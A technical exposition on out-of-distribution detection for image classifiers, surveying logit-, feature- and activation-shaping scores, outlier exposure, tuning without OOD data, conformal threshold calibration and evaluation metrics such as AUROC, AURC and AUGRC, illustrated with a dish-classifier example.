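The proven guarantees for deep networks are too loose to help developers choose a detector. Developers instead choose a score by what it measures and how well it has worked on test images. Most scores are post-hoc, meaning developers compute them from a trained classifier without retraining it.

A post-hoc score can use the outputs of the network's last two layers. The next-to-last layer turns each image x into a list of typically 512 to 2,048 numbers, called features and written h(x). The last layer combines the features into one logit per class, f₁(x), …, f_K(x) for K classes.

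### Scores computed from the logits

The softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the classifier's top probability:

S(x) = max_k exp(f_k(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The score needs only the logits. It detects OOD inputs only if they tend to make the classifier spread its probability across several known classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel dealt with adversarial inputs in a separate paper.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that uses the same exponentials but doesn't divide by their sum:

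S(x) = log Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

The energy score is the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits. An input's energy is the negative of this score, so in-distribution (ID) inputs should have a high score and low energy. The score is high whenever any logit is high, even if another logit is just as high.

Suppose a classifier has three classes: ramen, pho and pizza. A typical bowl of ramen gets logits (5, 1, 0), whose exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 152.1. The softmax confidence is 148.4/152.1, or 0.98, and the energy score is log 152.1, or 5.0.

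| Photograph | Logits | Softmax confidence | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a typical ramen | (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| a blurred soup | (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| a soup much like both ramen and pho | (8, 8, 0) | 0.50 | 8.7 |

Softmax confidence ranks the ambiguous soup last, while the energy score ranks it first. A softmax threshold of 0.6 would reject only the ambiguous soup, and an energy threshold of 3 would reject only the blurred one. If the ambiguous soup is an ordinary photograph from P, the energy score gives the right result under the distribution target. Softmax confidence works better under the error target, because the classifier's answer has an even chance of being wrong.

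The logarithm of softmax confidence equals the top logit minus the energy score, which for the ambiguous soup is 8 − 8.7, or −0.7. Liu and colleagues argue that this subtraction discards useful information, because the top logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for ID inputs. In one example, a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, the energy score cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets.

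Using the energy score for detection relies on the unstated assumption that the score is high where training inputs are dense. Liu and colleagues argue that training raises the score on those inputs by raising the logit of the correct class. But the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if every logit of an image rises by the same amount. Adding 5 to each of the blurred soup's logits would give (7, 6, 5) and raise its energy score from 2.4 to 7.4 without changing the loss. The loss therefore doesn't enforce a link between energy and density, so any link must come from the way networks happen to learn.

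ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, changes both the softmax formula and the image. It divides every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax, which gives a confidence S(x; T), and then moves each colour value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises this confidence:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The final score is S(x̃; T), the confidence on the altered image. The method works if the alteration raises confidence more on ID images than on OOD images.

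Liang and colleagues used T = 1000 in one experiment. At this temperature, softmax confidence ranks images almost exactly by the sum of the gaps between the top logit and each of the others. This sum is 9 for the typical ramen, 3 for the blurred soup and 8 for the ambiguous soup. Raising the temperature alone therefore moves the ambiguous soup from last place to a close second.

ODIN requires the gradient with respect to the input, a second pass through the network and, in its original form, OOD images for tuning. Liang and colleagues tried ten temperatures and 21 perturbation sizes ε on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) changed the search so that developers can choose ε without OOD images.

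### Scores computed from the features

Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features are from those of the nearest class. They computed the mean feature vector μ_c of every class c in the training data, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how the features vary around those means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

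S(x) = max_c −(h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class mean has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1 if it deviates only in the first feature, but 4/0.25 = 16 if it deviates only in the second.

The formula assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes share a covariance. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on a trained network's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption for every class.

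Results labeled "Mahalanobis" can come from substantially different detectors. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as OOD inputs, Lee and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 93.9% with the Mahalanobis formula alone, below ODIN's 96.7%. They reached 99.1% after adding an input perturbation like ODIN's and combining scores from several layers. To weight the layers, they trained a small classifier on 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images, or on adversarial images when they assumed no OOD images were available.

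Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption. They scaled every feature vector to length 1, giving z = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and scored a test input by its distance to the k-th nearest training example:

S(x) = −‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" uses k = 50 for CIFAR-10. The method needs the stored features of the training examples, and it relies on OOD inputs being farther from them than ID inputs are. This is often not the case if the features aren't scaled to length 1 or if the network spreads each class widely.

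On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance, although the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis distance accepted 9.2% of house-number images, while the nearest-neighbour score accepted 28.0%. On cropped scenes, the Mahalanobis distance accepted 67.7% and the nearest-neighbour score 18.5%. Sun and colleagues also trained a network with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in feature space. The nearest-neighbour score's average FPR95 on that network was 11.1%.

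Searching all the training features can be slow. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, avoid the search by measuring how much a test input would increase the diversity of each class's features. They summarise each class by one main direction in feature space and report that the score still works well with only 1% of the training data.

### Activation shaping

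Activation shaping alters the features before the last layer turns them into logits, and developers then usually compute the energy score from the logits. *ReAct* (2021) replaces each feature hᵢ with min(hᵢ, c), where c is a high percentile of the feature values for ID inputs. If c is 2, the features (0.5, 1, 9) become (0.5, 1, 2), so a single extreme value can no longer produce a high logit. ReAct therefore relies on OOD inputs causing unusually large feature values.

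ASH, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), removes an input's smallest feature values. Its simplest version sets the lowest 60% to zero, and other versions also rescale the rest. ASH is based on the assumption that small features add little to the separation between ID and OOD inputs.

Neither clipping features nor keeping only the largest ones reliably improves a score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports tests of both operations with nine scores on two kinds of network. The tests used a measure of the wrong answers that get past a detector. Clipping at the 90th percentile made the average of this measure worse for all nine scores on both kinds of network. A version of ASH that keeps the largest 35% of features hardly changed the average.

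| Score | Needed for each input | Needed for fitting | Designed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | logits | nothing | i.i.d. mistakes and shift |
| Energy | logits | nothing | shift |
| ODIN | logits, a gradient, a second pass | OOD images, in the original version | shift |
| Mahalanobis distance | features | labelled training data; OOD or adversarial images for the full version | shift and adversarial inputs |
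| Nearest neighbours | features, stored training features | training inputs and a choice of k | shift |
| ReAct and ASH | features and the last layer | a clipping percentile or a share of features to remove | shift |

### Whether such a classifier can detect OOD inputs at all

Li and colleagues argue that no score of this kind is sound. A classifier trained only on known classes can show that an input has unusual features or that the choice between known labels is uncertain, but neither is the same as the input coming from another distribution.

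If the network gives an ID image and an OOD image the same features, their logits are also the same, so no score computed from the features and logits can separate them. This is why feature distances failed to pick out the dogs in the test with aeroplanes, cats and trucks.

Li and colleagues estimated the overlap between ID and OOD features in larger networks by training a linear classifier to separate them, using labelled examples of both. Even with a very large network pre-trained on internet images, this oracle's AUROC on new ImageNet classes was more than five points below 100%. They call the shortfall irreducible, though a more flexible oracle might reduce it. The detectors they tested did worse than the linear oracle.

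Much of the remaining gap came from features irrelevant to the comparison. When Li and colleagues used OOD images to choose the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by an average of more than ten points across four networks. But the directions that helped the distance detect new ImageNet classes made it worse at detecting textures, plants and animals, so developers who don't know what the OOD inputs will be can't tell which directions to keep.

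The evidence on uncertainty scores is similar. Scores computed from the logits had an average FPR95 above 60% across 14 ImageNet networks. Li and colleagues also tested a language model that judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. Its uncertainty scores had an FPR95 above 95% on another dataset of sentence pairs, no better than accepting inputs at random. However, that dataset uses the same three labels, so a detector meant to reject only new classes should accept its inputs.

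A better model of the ID data doesn't solve the problem either. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by their exact ID density gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Ranking them from lowest to highest value gives 92.1%, even though this ignores the shape of the ID distribution. The optimal ranking uses the ratio of the two densities, which developers can't compute from ID data alone.

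Many scores separate ID from OOD datasets well in benchmarks, but they do worse when the OOD data closely resemble the training data. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists results for five leading detectors on an ImageNet classifier. AUROC was between 90% and 96% on far-OOD datasets, which hardly resemble the training data, but between 71% and 78% on near-OOD datasets, which resemble it closely. These results support using the scores on inputs like those in the far-OOD datasets, but they don't refute the objection for new classes that look like known ones, where it is strongest.

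Some poor results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised an AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still reports a gap between detectors and an oracle, similar to the one Li and colleagues found.

Another view, held by Guérin and colleagues, is that a detector should catch the classifier's mistakes. Developers then want to measure uncertainty about the label, at least for inputs from known classes. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives figures for three scores, averaged over 56 ImageNet networks. The third, GRAM, compares statistics of an input's features in many layers with those of the training data.

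| Score | Correct ID inputs against misclassified ID inputs | Correct ID inputs against OOD inputs | Misclassified ID inputs against OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

All three scores separate correctly classified inputs from OOD inputs about equally well by AUROC. Softmax confidence often gives misclassified ID inputs scores similar to those of OOD inputs, which is a problem if the detector should accept every ID input but harmless if it should reject both. GRAM detects misclassified inputs no better than chance, so it would be a poor choice for the i.i.d. setting.

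This reply supports using softmax confidence to detect mistakes on known classes, but not to detect new classes. A dog confidently labelled as a cat is also a mistake, and softmax confidence misses it for the reason Li and colleagues give. Classifier owners who want to reject both misclassified and OOD inputs might combine a logit score with a feature score, since the optimal rule adds the risk of a mistake to the odds of being OOD. Li and colleagues tried this by adding normalised softmax and Mahalanobis scores. The sum helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on two other OOD datasets.

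### Outlier exposure

Developers can give the classifier some information about OOD inputs by training it on examples. In outlier exposure, they add a set of auxiliary images known to be OOD, and train the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes for those images:

loss = average over ID examples of ℓ(f(x), y) + α · average over outliers of ℓ(f(x′), u)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, u assigns each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and α sets the weight of the outliers. For the dish classifier, the outliers might be photographs of pets, streets and people, each with a target probability of 10% for every dish.

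Fine-tuning with outliers can greatly improve detection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 classifier using a large collection of small web images as outliers, after removing those that also appear in CIFAR. This reduced the average FPR95 of softmax confidence from 51.0% to 8.5%.

A model can spread probability evenly across the classes and still give a high energy score. Logits of (8, 8, 8) exactly meet the target of equal probabilities, but their energy score is 9.1, higher than for any of the three photographs above. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a version that directly penalises ID inputs with an energy score below one limit and outliers with a score above a second, lower limit. This version had an average FPR95 of 3.3%.

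Outlier exposure assumes that whatever separates the auxiliary images from the ID data will also separate future OOD inputs from the ID data. According to *AP-OOD* (2026), outliers that fully represent future inputs are hard to find, so developers use a large, varied collection instead. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with images from other ImageNet classes as outliers. Detection improved on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from photographs.

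They found the same dependence when they gave the outliers their own class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. Similarly, training with photographs of pets and streets as outliers may teach the dish classifier to reject selfies without helping it reject a dish outside its training classes.

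Outlier exposure can also make the classifier less accurate. In Li and colleagues' experiment, it lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images by more than 10%, and accuracy on ordinary images fell too. According to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025), training on outliers usually lowers ID accuracy or requires a special training scheme. Liu and colleagues' energy version, however, kept ID accuracy about the same.

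### How the training recipe changes detection

Post-hoc scores also depend on how developers trained the classifier, even when they used no outliers in training. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, using eight OOD datasets. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes, which included various image augmentations, contrastive learning, adversarial training and longer schedules.

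The average AUROC tended to rise with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that level the correlation was −0.08, although many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier also makes a better detector. Krumpl and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a rise followed by a fall, but the fall is slight on average. It is pronounced for some detectors, such as ReAct, and negligible for others, such as GRAM.

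They attribute the fall to techniques such as MixUp, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. Such techniques compress the features and narrow the range of top logits, so ID and OOD inputs overlap more. Detectors that rely on unusually large feature values then lose that signal.

The OOD category (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The specific pairing of network and detector accounted for another 21%, more than either the network or the detector did alone. A ranking of detectors on one network is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on another.

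SCALE, an activation-shaping method, had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely across them, and the standard training recipe gave close to its best results. GRAM ranked second and was steadier, losing only 1.7 points of AUROC on average relative to the standard network. For networks with heavily customised training, Krumpl and colleagues recommend using scores based on distances or feature statistics, or testing scores on the network itself. They studied only ResNet-50 in detail, though a preliminary check on another architecture gave similar results.

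### Tuning without OOD data

Most scores have settings, such as k, ε or a clipping percentile. Researchers usually tune them on a set of OOD images, which inflates the results if those images resemble the test images. Liang and colleagues found that the choice of tuning images made little difference to ODIN. Mondal and colleagues found that the choice matters for more recent detectors, enough to change which one ranks first.

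They propose to simulate OOD inputs by leaving out some of the known classes:

1. Remove M classes at random from the training data, and train a new network on the rest.
2. Draw tuning sets in which the remaining classes count as ID and the removed classes as OOD.
3. Repeat this with other random choices of M classes, and search for the detector settings with the best average AUROC over all the networks and tuning sets.
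4. Try several values of M, and keep the one whose settings do best on newly drawn tuning sets.
5. Use those settings with the original network, which has learned every class.

Mondal and colleagues compared leaving out classes with tuning on random noise and tuning on adversarially altered ID images. Leaving out classes helped most with the detectors that have the most parameters, VRA with three and PLF with seven, which are both kinds of activation shaping. With CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the ID data, it gave the best AUROC in 10 of 12 comparisons for each of these detectors. A CIFAR-100 network with PLF separated its own classes from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 78.7% when tuned this way, compared with 51.8% when tuned on noise.

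The advantage was smaller elsewhere. Mondal and colleagues write that their method was best for PLF on all five OOD datasets with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but their table shows it was best on three. For ASH on a 200-class version of ImageNet, tuning on adversarial images gave the best result in all five comparisons.

They also compared their method with the usual practice of tuning on real OOD images. The largest loss was 3.4 points of AUROC, for PLF on ImageNet's far-OOD datasets. On both versions of ImageNet, all five detectors did worse on far-OOD datasets when tuned with their method than when tuned on real OOD images, while four of the five did slightly better on near-OOD datasets. This is expected, since a class left out of a dataset resembles the remaining classes. The comparison also favours real OOD images, because the benchmark takes its tuning images from the same collection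 as one of its far-OOD test sets.

The owners of the dish classifier could leave out a few dishes at a time in the same way. The resulting settings would be better suited to detecting an eleventh dish than to detecting selfies. The owners would also have to train many extra networks. Mondal and colleagues trained 50 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with ten random choices for each of five values of M.

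## Setting the threshold and testing on i.i.d. data

A fitted score only ranks photographs, so the owners of the dish classifier still have to choose a threshold. They can set it with held-out photographs of dishes and, if these have labels, test how well the detector catches the classifier's mistakes. It is harder to estimate how many OOD inputs the detector misses, but a sample of unlabelled uploads can sometimes replace labelled OOD inputs.

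### Calibrating the threshold

1. Set aside ID photographs that played no part in training the classifier, fitting the score or tuning its settings. Training photographs tend to score higher than fresh ones, so a threshold taken from them would be too high and cause extra false alarms.
2. Fix a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 5%.
3. Sort the held-out scores from lowest to highest and read off the threshold. With 1,000 photographs and a 5% rate, it is the 50th lowest score.
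4. Freeze the threshold and count how many photographs it rejects in a second fresh sample. If the owners move the threshold because of the result, they need another sample to confirm the new one.

A different 1,000 photographs would have given a slightly different threshold. The standard error of the false alarm rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/1000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that if the threshold is the ℓ-th lowest of n held-out scores and no two scores are equal, the true false alarm rate follows exactly a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution. For ℓ = 50 and n = 1,000, the rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. On a day with 100,000 dishes, a threshold set for 5% could therefore produce between 3,700 and 6,400 false alarms.

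With n photographs, the spread relative to the target rate α is roughly 1/√(nα), so a stricter target requires more photographs to achieve the same relative spread. With 1,000 photographs, the relative spread is about 14% for a 5% target and 45% for a 0.5% target.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked this distribution on photographs of house numbers. They split about 530,000 images into 53 calibration sets of 10,000, used each set to choose a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and measured the actual rate on all the other images. The spread of the 53 rates around 10% almost exactly matched the theoretical distribution.

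Owners who want more confidence that the false alarm rate will stay under its limit can set a lower threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a search for a threshold that keeps the rate under the limit with a chosen probability. For a 5% limit with 90% confidence and 1,000 photographs, the Beta distribution puts the threshold at the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th. This lowers the average false alarm rate to 4.1%, but the detector misses somewhat more OOD inputs.

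### Conformal p-values

Scores from different detectors have different scales, but a conformal p-value means the same thing for all of them. It compares a new input x with n held-out ID inputs:

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out scores at or below s(x)) / (n + 1)

Suppose nine held-out photographs of dishes have energy scores of 2.1, 3.0, 3.4, 3.9, 4.2, 4.6, 5.0, 5.3 and 6.1. A new photograph that scores 2.6 has a p-value of (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2, because one held-out score is lower. A photograph that scores 1.5 has a p-value of 0.1, the smallest possible with nine held-out photographs. A detector that rejects inputs with p ≤ 0.05 would therefore never reject anything with fewer than 19 held-out photographs. With 1,000, it rejects exactly the inputs that score below the 50th lowest held-out score.

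The false alarm guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the held-out inputs and the new one is equally probable. I.i.d. inputs are exchangeable. If the new photograph in the example is an ordinary dish, it is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks, so it has the lowest score with probability 1/10. In general, an ID input has a p-value of α or less with probability at most α. This probability is an average over possible held-out samples, so a particular threshold can still have a false alarm rate of 6%.

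The argument does not depend on what the score measures. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, note that the guarantee comes from the calibration procedure and holds for any detector. A score that gave each photograph a random number would satisfy it, and would reject 5% of dishes and 5% of selfies. The guarantee therefore does not limit missed detections. Some shifts are also too small for any score to detect. Caron and colleagues prove that when the distance between P and Q shrinks fast enough as the batch grows, their batch test detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms.

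Covariate shift breaks exchangeability because the new photographs come from a different distribution than the held-out ones. Suppose dish scores follow a normal distribution and a new camera lowers them all by half a standard deviation. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then rejects 12.6% of dishes. These alarms are correct under the distribution target, but under the new-class target the day's false alarms rise from 5,000 to 12,600.

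Weighting the held-out scores can correct for a milder shift. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each score by the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which measures how much more common the input is under the new distribution. Suppose 900 of 1,000 held-out photographs were taken by day and 100 in the evening, but customers now send equal numbers of both. Each daytime photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each evening photograph gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

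The correction makes the sample less informative, since 100 photographs now carry half the weight. In *Beyond Validity*, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) measure this with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is 360 here. They treat it as a rough guide, because the threshold depends mainly on the weights of the lowest-scoring photographs. The owners also have to estimate the ratio. If the new camera takes pictures that the old one never could, no held-out photograph can represent them, and the owners need a new held-out sample.

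### Testing abstention

To test how well the detector identifies the classifier's mistakes, researchers sort the predictions on held-out labelled inputs from most to least confident. They then plot the selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions) at every possible coverage (the fraction of predictions accepted), which gives the risk-coverage curve.

Suppose a classifier makes ten predictions, and those ranked fourth, eighth and tenth by confidence are wrong.

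| Predictions accepted | Newest prediction | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | right | 1 | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | wrong | 2 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | right | 2 | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 100% | 30.0% |

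Owners who need 70% coverage would accept a selective risk of 14.3%, and those with a fixed penalty for abstaining can use Chow's rule. To compare scores without choosing a coverage, researchers use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* computes it as the mean of the selective risks, which is 15.3% here. This is the expected selective risk if the coverage is picked at random.

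A second summary is the AUROC for correct answers against errors. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of a correct answer and an error, and the correct answer ranks higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 76%. The AUROC doesn't depend on how many errors the classifier makes, so a classifier with 95% accuracy could have the same AUROC as this one, which has 70% accuracy.

The AURC reflects accuracy, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives too much weight to a few very confident errors. Among ten predictions ranked from most to least confident, moving an error from second place to first raises the AURC by 10 points, because the selective risk at 10% coverage goes from 0 to 100%. Moving an error from tenth place to ninth raises it by only 1.1 points.

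They propose dividing the accepted errors by the number of all predictions, including rejected ones. At 40% coverage in the example, this generalized risk is 1/10 instead of 1/4. The area under its curve, the AUGRC, has a simple relation to accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the ten predictions, the AUGRC is 0.05 + 0.045, or 9.5%. Moving an error up one place in the ranking now adds one percentage point, wherever the error starts. If accuracy were 95% and the AUROC stayed the same, the AUGRC would be 1.3%.

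The choice of measure affects which score looks best. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six i.i.d. test sets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, the method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking of errors had the better AURC. A handful of the other method's 446 errors were very confident, and these were on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. An owner who cannot tolerate a single confident mistake may still prefer the AURC's weighting, but should first check whether such mistakes are due to faulty labels.

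### How many alarms are real

When OOD inputs are rare, most alarms will be false even at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose 1% of 100,000 daily uploads are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 50%. The detector then flags 4,950 ID uploads and 500 OOD uploads, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

| | Detector rejects | Detector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
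| OOD inputs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | 5,450 | 94,550 | 100,000 |

Only 500 of the 5,450 alarms, or 9.2%, are real. A better score would help little at the same threshold, because 83% of alarms would be false even if the detector caught all 1,000 OOD inputs. If 10% of uploads were OOD and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 5,000 of 9,500 alarms would be real. AUROC and FPR95 would not change, because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are.

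If a person has to check each alarm, the owners may prefer to limit the share of alarms that are false. The expected value of this share is called the false discovery rate. For a batch of m inputs, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate at or below a chosen level α. It sorts the inputs' p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and rejects the k inputs with the smallest p-values.

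Suppose four of ten uploads have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.02 and 0.045, and the other six have p-values above 0.2. For α = 10%, the limits for the four smallest are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The procedure rejects three uploads, whereas a fixed cut-off at 0.05 would reject four. Conformal p-values computed from the same held-out sample are not independent, but Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over held-out samples. Hennhöfer and colleagues tested the procedure on a standard dataset of space shuttle readings with a target false discovery rate of 20%. In their example run, 18% of the alarms were false and the detector caught 99% of the anomalies.

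Results can be far worse when anomalies are rare. With n held-out inputs, a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), which may be too large for the procedure to reject anything. With 1,000 held-out inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 10%, the procedure must reject either at least ten inputs or none. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculate that a perfect score detects every anomaly if the batch contains ten, but only 3.1% of them on average if it contains five. For a score with an AUROC of 99%, they found that the procedure detects an average of 43% of anomalies when there are twenty and 10% when there are ten.

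### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Hennhöfer and Preisach constructed two scores that both have an AUROC of 90%. The probability that an anomaly falls below the threshold, and is therefore detected, is 1 − (1 − u)⁹ for score A and u^(1/9) for score B, where u is the false alarm rate.

| False alarm rate | Score A catches | Score B catches |
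|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.4% | 55.5% |
| 5% | 37.0% | 71.7% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 92.6% |

Score A is better only if the owners can tolerate a great many false alarms. In tests with 1,000 held-out inputs and batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them anomalies, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% caught 0.02% of the anomalies with score A and 49.5% with score B. A score with the shape of B but an AUROC of 80% also did better than A in these tests when the procedure used exact p-values.

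AUROC also doesn't show how far a threshold can move before performance suffers. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) compares imaginary detectors whose scores lie between 0 and 1. Two of them have an AUROC of 100%. One puts ID and OOD inputs at opposite ends of the scale, so almost any threshold works. The other leaves hardly any gap between ID and OOD scores, so a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

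They propose plotting the false alarm rate and the missed detection rate against the threshold and averaging the areas under the two curves to get the AUTC, where lower is better. The AUTC is 5.2% for the detector with the wide gap and 42.7% for the other. But rescaling the scores, for example by taking logarithms, changes the AUTC even though the detector can still make the same decisions. The AUTC also requires scores between 0 and 1, and the energy score isn't limited to that range. Rescaling doesn't affect the decisions made with a threshold set at a percentile of held-out scores, so the AUTC is more useful for judging one detector's margin for error than for comparing different kinds of score.

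Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also criticize the common practice of choosing a separate threshold for each OOD dataset. This criticism is harder to answer, because a detector in service has one threshold for all inputs. FPR95 avoids the problem, because its threshold depends only on the ID data. But some studies, including that of Novello and colleagues, swap ID and OOD inputs in its definition, so the threshold changes with each OOD dataset and can't be set in advance without examples of the OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold on ID data, or on OOD data kept out of the final test, and using it throughout.

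An AUROC is an estimate from a limited test set. Novello and colleagues corrected published methods' AUROCs so that, with 99% confidence, the curve doesn't understate false alarms at any threshold. The correction usually lowered the AUROCs by one to two points, more than the reported margin of many new methods over old ones.

### Estimating missed detections from a contaminated sample

The owners can estimate missed detections without labelled OOD inputs if they have unlabelled uploads and know what share show unknown classes. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues developed this method in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022). It uses a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and a contaminated sample, in which a share α of the inputs belong to unknown classes.

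At any threshold, the rejection rate in the contaminated sample is a weighted average:

R_mixture = (1 − α) R_clean + α R_unknown

Solving for the detection rate on unknown classes gives

R_unknown = (R_mixture − (1 − α) R_clean) / α

Suppose 10% of uploads show unknown dishes, and at a given threshold the detector rejects 14% of the contaminated sample and 5% of the clean one. The detection rate is (0.14 − 0.9 × 0.05)/0.1, or 95%. In a contaminated sample of 10,000 uploads, the detector rejects 1,400. About 450 of these are false alarms among the 9,000 known dishes, so it catches about 950 of the 1,000 unknown ones.

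To choose a threshold, the owners score both samples and repeat this calculation at every observed score. They then take the lowest threshold at which the estimated detection rate reaches their target, because a lower threshold causes fewer false alarms. For a given target, the choice of scoring function affects only the false alarm rate. With a poor one, the detector can still catch 95% of unknown dishes, but it may have to reject most of the known ones too.

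Dividing by α magnifies sampling error. If chance raised the contaminated sample's rejection rate from 14% to 15%, the estimated detection rate would be an impossible 105%. With 10,000 uploads in each sample, the standard error of the estimated 95% detection rate is about four percentage points.

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues prove a guarantee of the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) kind. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true detection rate is no more than ε below the target if each sample contains more than

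n = ½ ln(2/(1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − α)/α)²

inputs. For δ = 5% and ε = 5 points, the formula requires about 7,900 inputs per sample when half the uploads are unknown, 315,000 when 10% are, and 35 million when 1% are. A target of 95% then guarantees 90%. The owners can reduce the burden by collecting the contaminated sample where unknown dishes are common. The threshold remains valid if their share later changes, as long as the unknown dishes themselves come from the same distribution.

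Experiments suggest that far smaller samples can be enough. In simulations with 100 to 10,000 inputs per sample, the detection rate often fell short of the 95% target when both the sample and α were small, but usually reached it otherwise. The team also tested eight real datasets by treating some of the classes as unknown. The detection rate was very close to 95% on the four datasets with the largest samples, including two image collections. On the six datasets that weren't image collections, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.06% to 85%, depending mostly on how well the score separated the classes.

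The method is very sensitive to the assumed value of α. If the owners assume too low a share, they overestimate the detection rate. In the example, assuming a share of 9.5% raises the estimate from 95% to 99.7%, so the owners would lower the threshold and miss more unknown dishes than they intended.

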